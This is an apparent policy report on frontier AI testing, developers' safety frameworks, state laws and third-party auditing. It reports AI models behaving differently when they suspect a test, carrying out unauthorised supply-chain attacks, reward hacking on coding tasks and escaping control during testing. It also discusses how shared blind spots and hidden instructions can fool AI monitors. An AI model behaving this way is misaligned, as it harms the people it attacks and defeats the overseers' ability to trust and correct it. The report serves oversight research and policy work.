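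AISI researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that testers count bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. AISI found in September that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, which by that standard is a real warning.

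Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the models recognised the test (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026). If training improved the models, they will also behave better in use, but they may not if they only recognised the test.

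The latest models usually consider whether they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on the institute's pre-release tests. In one, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model may consider this possibility without believing it, and even a model that suspects a test can behave as it would otherwise.

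Anthropic comes closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal states, and a judge then decides whether awareness of a test shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the judge found this in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether the change was for better or worse.

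An invented example shows why the size of the effect matters. A model breaks its rules in 1% of tasks that it takes to be real and in 0.1% of tasks where it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of evaluation runs, testers will observe a failure rate of

0.96 × 0.1% + 0.04 × 1% = 0.136%.

If the model suspects a test in only 5% of real use, the rate in real use is 0.955%, about seven times as high. If the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, the 96% would make no difference. cheema calls this property evaluation invariance. Regulators should value it more than a model's inability to notice tests, since models will probably get better at noticing them.

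### Audits that depend on the auditor

Developers and researchers increasingly use one AI model to test another, because human testing is slow and expensive. In Petri, a widely used tool for this, an auditor model writes a scenario and simulates both the user and the computer system. The model under test responds, and a judge model scores the result from 1 to 10.

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, ran 20 such audits for most combinations of auditor, tested model and type of behaviour. One type was reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround on a coding task that is impossible to do properly. xAI's Grok 4.5 scored 1.70 on average, close to the minimum, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, but 4.78 when Grok 4.5 audited itself. A regulator who set the limit at 3 would have passed or failed the model depending on which auditor was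 used.

Background material changed the scores even more. The table shows the effect of giving each auditor a real software project to draw on, or records of the tested model's behavior on a similar test.

| Auditor of Grok 4.5 | No extra material | Software project | Records of earlier behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.70 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Grok 4.5 | 4.78 | 1.32 | 9.07 |

The records came with a short summary of the earlier test, and that summary alone produced most of the increase. The auditor seems to have learned more about what kind of test to set up than about this particular model. The records had no such effect in another scenario, where the behaviour was described in different words.

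A simple correction for a strict or lenient auditor would not fix this. On sycophancy, which the researchers defined as supporting a bad change to the code when the user insists, GPT-5.6 Sol gave Grok 4.5 the higher score, 3.35 against 2.35. The study covered only coding tasks and two tested models, and no human checked the judges' scores. These limits are good reasons not to generalise from the numbers, but they don't make a single automated score safer to use as a legal limit. Automated audits are still useful for finding examples of bad behaviour for people to examine.

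### Who can act on a bad result?

A test protects the public only if someone acts on the result. The strongest response is to delay the release, but regulators in Europe, Britain and the United States have little power to do that.

Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk doesn't need official approval before release. The European Commission can now evaluate such models itself and restrict their access to the market, as The Next Web reported in August 2026. In principle it could use this power to delay a launch, but it would need evidence early, and the Act's exemption for testing before a model reaches the market could make that evidence harder to get.

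AISI relies on developers, who let it test models early and switch off their filters for the tests. It can't stop a release. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026, and OpenAI launched the model later that month, rating it Critical for cyber risk. The launch was consistent with AISI's result, because AISI tested the model without safeguards and the public gets it with them. But the safety of the launch depended on whether those safeguards were strong enough, which AISI's result can't show.

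The test did help potential victims prepare, because the National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. However, AISI published the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the launch, when customers already had the model.

Testing in the United States has also relied on companies' consent. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give a federal testing body, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to major new models before and after release. The White House Accord of September 2026 adds auditors whom the companies hire, and their access and independence raise separate problems.

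Cooperation has led to at least one clear repair. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (September 2025), OpenAI reports that CAISI found two unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take control of the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but found the weaknesses after its release, so the case supports testing after release as much as before it.

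The system changed because of a government test, and nobody had to order the change. This is good evidence that voluntary testing can work when the problem is a software flaw that the developer also wants to fix and can easily fix. It is weak evidence of what a developer would do if a test showed that its most profitable model attacks strangers and fixing it would take months of retraining.

A regulator would also need to decide in advance what counts as a bad result. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2 helps scientists with difficult biological work, graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the results without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that the model had not reached its next biological risk threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have reached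 it. Unless that number is set beforehand, a developer can respond to any result by deciding that the threshold is slightly higher.

If releases had to wait for a government test, problems at the tester would delay them. AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations after the Mythos 5 accident. It could not resume most of its testing until around 1 October, about two months later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A law that requires government testing therefore needs to provide for a second qualified tester or set a rule for what happens when none is available.

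### Making results predict real use

Few pre-release tests have a published record of how well they predict a model's behaviour after release. Evaluators could write down, before a release, how often they expect each of several dozen failures to occur. Independent researchers could then count those failures in a random sample of real use, with private details removed. A single release would prove little, but comparing the forecasts with the counts across 20 or 30 releases would show which tests are worth relying on. For catastrophes, researchers would have to count milder events of the same type, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission.

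Testers also need a standard way of getting the best performance out of a model. At a minimum, a report should state the exact version of the model, the tools and budget it had, the number of attempts, and which safeguards were on. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditor models before relying on one. A regulator could also have every auditor test the same few open-weight models alongside the new one, to see whether any auditor finds less than the others. Repeating a test need not cost much. AISI's 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 at the median price, whereas building the network took five months.

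Making a test more realistic may also weaken it. Earlier research had found that giving an automated auditor real software projects made its scenarios more convincing. In the experiment by Slater and colleagues, the same step cut Grok 4.5's reward hacking score from 4.78 to 1.32 when Grok was also the auditor. The lower score may be the better prediction, if models cheat less when a task seems real. But perhaps the project narrowed the range of scenarios the auditor produced and led it to set weaker traps, which would make the lower score falsely reassuring. Researchers could test these explanations by keeping the trap the same and changing only how real its surroundings look. This would also measure evaluation invariance, since the difference between the two versions is the effect that Anthropic did not estimate.

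The most realistic test would connect a model to the real internet, as AISI did in July. AISI has since tightened its controls on internet access and now monitors its evaluations as they run. Testers therefore need an imitation of the internet that is realistic enough that a frontier model treats it as real, and isolated enough that the model's mistakes can't hurt anyone.

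## Do published safety frameworks change what developers do?

Leading developers publish safety frameworks, which typically name dangerous capabilities, commit the company to testing for them, and describe what it will do if a model has one. California already requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, and similar laws in New York and Illinois will soon take effect.

These laws rest on the theory that a company will keep to its own written rules if it expects consequences for breaking them. The company writes the rules because it knows the technology better than a legislature does. Outsiders then compare its conduct with the rules. If they find a gap, the state can impose a penalty, and customers, employees and investors may lose trust. The theory fails if the rules are too vague to break, if outsiders can't see what the company does, or if the company can rewrite a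 rule whenever it becomes inconvenient.

### What the laws require

According to the think tank Brookings, California's SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to cover how the company applies national and international standards, uses independent assessments, organises its internal oversight, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year. Before releasing a new or substantially modified frontier model, a developer must also publish a report on how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

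The company chooses its own rules. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, as saying that the only requirement is to "follow through" on those rules. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's RAISE Act sets a similar maximum penalty for a first violation, according to The Paypers. A new state office can write further rules, so New York may be able to demand more detail without passing another law. Illinois SB 315 requires audits, so someone will be responsible for comparing a company's conduct with its framework.

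The EU relies on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Zhu (2026) explains in *Silent Revision* how the Code and California's SB 53 treat changes to a framework. Signatories of the Code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months. They must send the AI Office each update within five business days, with a changelog that states how and why the framework changed. SB 53 gives a large developer 30 days after a material modification to publish the new text and a justification. Both therefore allow a company to weaken its framework if it explains why.

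At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, major developers promised to publish safety frameworks. California passed SB 53 the following year, so the laws are not the reason frameworks exist. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, describes SB 53 as formalising what Anthropic and a few others already did, and as compelling laboratories with weaker practices to disclose more.

### Changes that companies don't announce

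Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how easily a reader can discover that a company has changed its rules. He collected the public versions of 12 developers' frameworks and each company's own account of its revisions. He traced individual commitments across 12 revisions, in 710 rows of data. He counted a change as material if it altered a commitment's scope, threshold, responsible party, strength, disclosure or consequence.

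For eight of the revisions, which together contained 392 material changes, the company had published some account, such as a changelog or an announcement. A reader of the account alone would have learned what changed, and in which direction, for only 36% of the changes. For another 34%, the company named the commitment or its general subject but left out the direction or substance of the change. The remaining 30% did not appear in the account. Zhu's strict measure of silence combines the last two groups, giving 64%.

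Readers can miss changes that make a safety framework less precise. One version of Google DeepMind's framework set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate research and development, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate as an example. Google DeepMind announced the next version by saying it had "sharpened" its capability levels, but that version referred only to "historical rates", so an outsider can no longer calculate when a model crosses the threshold.

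| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Silent, strict measure | Not mentioned at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 67% | 42% |
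| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 71% | 25% |

The other four revisions were xAI's, and xAI published no account of any of them.

Across all 12 revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, and counting these as changes lowers the share to 48%. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

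SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes has not visibly helped so far. The share of changes made silently was 60% in the three revisions completed before the law took effect and 67% in the five completed afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to tell whether the law had any effect.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. A Claude model coded the documents first, other Claude instances checked its work, and Zhu settled the disagreements, so no second person coded the documents independently. The coders often disagreed about whether a company had announced a change fully or only partly. They agreed much more on whether the company had mentioned it at all, which makes the 30% figure more reliable than the 64%. Both rates also fell when Zhu counted whole sections instead of single commitments, the strict one from 64% to 49% and the lenient one from 30% to 20%.

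Even the lower figures would be a problem for an auditor, because an auditor who reads only the current version accepts every unannounced change as part of the standard. Zhu therefore proposes that companies list each material change and its direction. A redline, a copy with every edit marked, would also meet this duty. When Anthropic moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, its redline marked all five material changes, while its written summaries, on the strict measure, did not announce two of them. A redline is easy to produce and hard to dispute, though it doesn't show which edits matter.

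### Statements of compliance on Hugging Face

Smaller developers also publish statements about the law, and most are hard to check. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched the documentation, discussions and change records of public projects on Hugging Face for references to the AI Act. They covered projects created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models.

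The search returned 3,332 records, but the researchers discarded 1,764. Many were false matches for the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for the Arosi language. Two people independently sorted the records into categories and agreed on 96%. Of the 1,394 model cards (the pages that document a model) that mentioned the Act, 1,128 mostly stated who was responsible for complying, not how anyone had complied. For example, a card might leave legal compliance to whoever uses the model.

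Very few of the millions of cards on the site mentioned the Act. This is weak evidence about compliance, because many small models fall outside the Act's main duties and a developer can comply without mentioning the law. The statements' content is more informative. A sentence that assigns responsibility to the user gives a regulator nothing to compare with the developer's conduct. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues also cite an earlier study that scored 100 model cards against the Act's documentation requirements and found that they usually included technical details but largely lacked safety information.

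### What happens when someone alleges a breach

The first dispute over SB 53 began within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "High" for cyber risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had not applied the special safeguards against deception and sabotage that its framework required for such a model. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that kind of autonomy.

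OpenAI may have always meant the rule that way. But it clarified the wording in a document released with the model, so outsiders could not have known beforehand which safeguards to expect. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

A second allegation, made in September, depends less on interpretation. OpenAI had published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to meet legal requirements. It commits the company to giving each new model a risk tier for cyber offence, weapons (such as biological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. If a court counted each of the 12 missing tiers as a separate violation, OpenAI would face a maximum penalty of $12 million.

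OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach. But according to the Midas Project, that framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the missing tiers internally, but outsiders have no way to find out whether it did.

A numerical limit makes a gap between a developer's framework and its conduct much easier to see. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a coding model. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%. The limit may have led xAI to train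 a more honest model, or xAI may have stopped working on the problem once the score was just low enough. Either would be a change in practice, but the score could also be a coincidence.

Google's case was about whether an update was large enough to need new tests. Under its framework, Google commits to an evaluation when an update materially increases performance. In February 2026, an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that the Deep Think update had been running on that model from the start.

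Gallagher's article presents the Midas Project's research, so nearly all of these allegations come from one organisation. No court has ruled on any of them. They still show that outsiders can check a public release against a published rule, at least when the rule is specific.

Comparing rules with conduct inside a company is much harder, even for a state. On 15 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and misled the public about how closely it monitored its tests. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give detailed information about all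 the incidents.

The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. SB 53 may still matter to the case, because unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes. But California could sue companies for misleading the public before it had a law on safety frameworks. If the state wins mainly because the public was misled, the case will show that public assurances can have legal consequences, but not that SB 53 added any.

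### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause if a model reached a dangerous capability before the required safeguards were ready. Gallagher considers this the strongest promise in any developer's framework. Version 3.0 removed it in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, argued that a rule that could force a commercially devastating pause created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. Jared Kaplan told *TIME* that Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while its competitors were "blazing ahead".

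Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted this in 2024, writing that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors who pay for billion-dollar training runs won't accept promises that reduce their returns. Gallagher adds that Anthropic had kept the promise outside the scope of SB 53. Just before the law took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them.

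SB 53 would have offered little protection even if the pause had been in the legal document. Anthropic could have removed the pause as long as it published the new text and a justification within 30 days. Such a framework binds a company only until the company changes it, so the law mainly discourages companies from breaking rules they haven't removed.

Changing a framework publicly exposes a developer to criticism, and Anthropic accepted that criticism when it explained at length why it was loosening its unilateral commitments. Much of the same revision attracted less attention. Zhu could not find any mention of 27 material changes in Anthropic's account, including the removal of a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

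Karnofsky's account is also the best evidence that a framework can affect decisions inside a company, though not quite as its designers hoped. If the pause commitment had meant nothing, nobody would have felt pressure to avoid triggering it. That pressure was on the company's own assessment of what its model could do, so a firm promise is safer when someone outside the company measures whether its conditions are met.

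Gallagher, a critic of Anthropic, writes that the policy failed because its requirements applied to Anthropic alone. Anthropic's Kaplan gives a similar explanation, but his reasoning supports dropping the promise, while Gallagher wants the same minimum standards for everyone. SB 53 makes every large developer publish rules but lets each one choose how strict they are, so it does not settle the disagreement.

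A legislature could slow the weakening of companies' safety frameworks without writing the rules itself. For example, a stricter rule could apply at once, while a looser one applied only to models whose training began after the company announced it. Anthropic could still have dropped the pause, but not for a model already in training. However, a company would be stuck for a while with a rule that had turned out to be useless, and might therefore promise less from the start.

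### How detailed should a framework be?

Supporters of SB 53 describe its approach as "trust but verify", a phrase from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* sets out the reasoning. Governments that regulate too early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed to severe harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. Public bodies then verify the companies' claims, and legislators can use the results to write better laws.

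Singer and colleagues say the level of detail in frameworks is one of California's important early choices, but they also say the state needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. The second point seems more urgent, because California has begun to trust companies' frameworks before it has much ability to verify them. Its dispute with OpenAI over the subpoenas suggests that companies won't always volunteer the information it needs.

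SB 53's penalties also discourage specific commitments. Suppose one company writes 40 specific commitments and keeps all but two. It could owe $2 million. A competitor that writes four vague commitments may never clearly break one, and so owe nothing. The law would then punish the more informative company, even if its models were safer.

The policy analyst Dean Ball thinks it is a strength that SB 53 isn't prescriptive, because the technology moves faster than legislators do. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write technical rules, but points to accounting as an alternative. In the United States, an expert nonprofit writes the accounting standards under a federal regulator's oversight, so companies don't write the rules that auditors check them against.

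A regulator could take a smaller step by specifying what a framework must cover and letting the company decide the details. For each risk, the framework would have to name the capability that triggers action, the test that detects it, the person who decides, and the consequence. A company could still choose a weak threshold, but outsiders could see that it was weak. This rule would work better for capabilities that testers can measure, such as breaking into networks, than for loss of control, for which few good tests exist.

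### Looking for a change in practice

The first steps in the effect chain can be observed. Large developers publish frameworks, and the laws seem to have led to at least two new ones, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework and OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Both companies also have an older, voluntary framework. OpenAI says its newer document explains how existing practices align with regulatory requirements, which suggests that the law changed documentation more than practices.

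There is less evidence that frameworks change what developers do. OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its Preparedness Framework, so it clearly uses the framework to organise some of its work. Karnofsky's account and xAI's 49% score suggest that published limits can influence people inside a company. None of this shows that SB 53 caused a developer to delay a model or add a safeguard, let alone that fewer people were harmed as a result.

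Better archives would make part of this research much easier. Zhu could not retrieve three known framework versions, and found nine files whose text companies had replaced while keeping the same file name or address. Anthropic's compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so nobody outside it can check the changelog against them. A state could fix this by requiring companies to file every version in a dated public archive.

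Release reports also need a common format. For each model and each risk, a company could state the threshold, the test result, the safeguards, the decision and its date. OpenAI's missing tiers would then have appeared as 12 empty fields, and researchers could compare developers without first working out which of two frameworks a company was using.

To learn whether frameworks change decisions, researchers need companies' internal records. For several dozen launches, they could compare the plan before a risk assessment with what the company did afterwards, looking for delays, added safeguards and cancelled releases. They also need a comparison, because a company may cite its framework for a decision it would have made anyway. OpenAI offers one because its voluntary framework already covered cyber risk, while only its newer legal document covers loss of control. If that document changed practice,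 OpenAI's records should show more work on loss of control after May 2026 than a general increase in safety work and the Hugging Face attack in July would explain.

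## What must auditors be able to see, and who should choose and pay them?

Outsiders could not find out whether OpenAI had assigned its missing risk tiers internally, but an auditor with access to the company's records could have. In a third-party audit, an independent body checks a system or company against stated claims or standards. The auditor's access limits what the audit can establish, and how far people should trust the findings depends partly on who chose and paid the auditor.

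### Three kinds of access

With query access, often called black-box access, an auditor asks the model questions and reads the answers. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car. An auditor can use query access to show how a model behaves, for example that it can write a working cyberattack or that a hiring tool favours men. Cen and Alur consider it the minimum for any audit, because the same training data can produce many different models, so an auditor has to test the finished one to learn how it behaves. But the auditor can't tell from the answers why the developer built the model as it did, or whether the developer followed its own procedures.

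An auditor with access to a model's internals can examine its parameters and its activations as it runs. The auditor can also fine-tune the model to bring out hidden abilities, or look for signs that it is deliberately doing badly on a test. These methods support stronger claims about what the model cannot do, but they don't show whether customers get the same model or who approved its release.

To check claims about the company itself, auditors need documents, training records and conversations with staff. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook, which around 2017 counted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor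 who had seen the ranking formula might have questioned it sooner, though the formula alone would not have shown its effect.

Documents can also overwhelm an auditor. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks a million documents are as useless as none, and that auditors "need access to people, primarily".

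### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion but deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. The costs in the table are the paper's rough estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor sees | What the audit can catch | What it would miss |
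|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Answers from several versions of one system, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some model internals; samples of training logs; decision records; interviews with staff | Sloppy practice; cherry-picked test results | Problems in areas not sampled; long-running concealment |
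| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; any person or process; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

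The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At level 1, the auditor largely accepts what the company says. A level 2 auditor relies mostly on evidence collected directly, but still assumes the company is not actively deceiving anyone. A level 3 auditor drops that assumption for most purposes. Level 4 is for readers who expect the company to cheat whenever it can, as rival governments might if they had to verify an agreement on AI.

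A low-level audit can be correct and still mislead. Brundage and colleagues describe an auditor who finds that a company's best-known product is well controlled but misses a riskier model elsewhere in the company. The Hugging Face attack shows how much this can matter, because most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. A level 1 audit of the commercial GPT-5.6 Sol could have been done perfectly without covering the research model at all.

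Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 now for frontier AI in general, since a few early assessments already reach it. They set level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers, and expected it to become feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors agreed on standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. Practice still fell short of level 2 in August. When METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI, their researchers learned things that no level 1 audit would reveal, but they had six days instead of months, and OpenAI set the scope.

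The upper two levels are not yet feasible, mostly because an auditor would have to show that nothing important is missing. An employee could carry a model's parameters out of a data centre on a USB stick, and somebody could switch off a safety filter in a moment. To rule out hidden models, an auditor would need reliable evidence of what all the company's chips had been doing, which no developer can yet provide efficiently. The findings would also need constant updating. The records that would convince a sceptic are often the ones a thief or competitor most wants. Brundage and colleagues suggest that level 3 could be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year if large investments began soon, but they say both dates are uncertain.

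### A trial with 473 factories

The best evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications, could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. At most plants, taking and analysing the samples cost more than that, so auditors often cannot have taken all the measurements.

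Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to it. Each of these plants had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the half of auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

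Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. The new system lowered that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so hiring more honest people does not explain the improvement. About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that average emissions at plants under the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures the typical spread among plants). The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions.

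This trial is one of the few studies of auditing that follow a change in the rules through to its effect on the harm itself. The trial can't show which part of the package mattered most, because every treated plant got all of it. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. An auditor can take both the higher fee and a bribe if nobody re-checks the readings, and a reputation for leniency still brings in business if plants choose their own auditors.

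### Would it work for a handful of AI companies?

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest, but money may be the smaller part of it. Brundage and colleagues point out that developers take part in outside evaluations voluntarily, so an evaluator who embarrasses a developer may not get access to its next model. METR worked at OpenAI without payment, so a central fund alone would not have changed who set the scope of the evaluation. A regulator copying Gujarat's approach would also have to take control of access and scope away from the company.

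Re-checking would also be harder than in Gujarat, where a second team could measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the two numbers. Deciding whether a developer has followed its safety framework involves much judgement, and two honest auditors may disagree. Test results are easier to repeat. With only six or so companies, re-checking a random fifth of them would mean about one a year, so it would make more sense to re-check a fifth of the findings in every audit.

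Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat's trial drew on 42 audit firms in its first year and 34 in its second, and far fewer organisations can examine a frontier model. A developer may also have good security reasons to refuse a particular auditor. The regulator could keep a list of accredited auditors and let a developer object to one of them, with reasons.

Finally, the plants probably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to act on honest reports. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, and it saved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. An honest report on an AI company will have less effect if nobody is ready to act on it.

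The trial is therefore good evidence that the usual arrangement can corrupt audits, even when the rules on paper are strict, and that changing it can help. It doesn't show how large the gain would be for AI.

### When two reviewers miss the same faults

An honest auditor adds little if it overlooks the same things as the developer. Suppose that the developer's own reviewers miss 10% of a system's faults and an outside auditor also misses 10%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, and each reviewer misses a share p of the faults, the share that both miss is

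p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

Out of 1,000 faults, the developer misses 100. An independent auditor would catch 90 of those, but an auditor who tends to miss the same faults as the developer would catch only 45. Both auditors find 900 of the 1,000 faults overall, so a test of general skill would not reveal the difference.

Adding more auditors of the same kind doesn't solve this. By a standard formula from survey statistics, n auditors with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At a correlation of 0.5, ten auditors are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones, and adding more never raises that figure above two.

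This matters more as auditors use AI models to do the work. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies these formulas to AI auditors, which may run on the same family of models as the system they examine. A hidden instruction that hijacks an agent may also fool a monitor built on the same model. The paper cites a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided only about as much information as two independent votes, so choosing different brands may not make auditors independent enough.

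Ghanem and Al-Bander propose grading an audit's independence on who controls the auditor, which components the auditor shares with the audited system, and who could have altered the evidence. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three. They calculate that an internal team using a second agent of the same model family and the provider's own logs would find 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is an illustration of the danger rather than a measurement, because it depends on values they assumed, including that 90% of the AI auditor's misses come from shared causes.

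An auditor that uses the same model as the system it audits isn't always lenient. In the automated audits by Slater and colleagues, Grok 4.5 gave itself a much higher score for reward hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol gave it. People also share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Researchers could directly measure how much a developer's and an auditor's blind spots overlap by planting known faults in a test system and counting how many both miss.

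### The audits now on their way

Illinois will be the first to require audits. California and New York only require large developers to describe how they use outside assessors (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The Illinois requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The yearly audit covers both compliance with the law and the internal controls meant to ensure it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

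The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version from before final passage, gives the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted copies of what the developer publishes. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The lead auditor must sign the report, which describes any material deviations from the law and the auditor's conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

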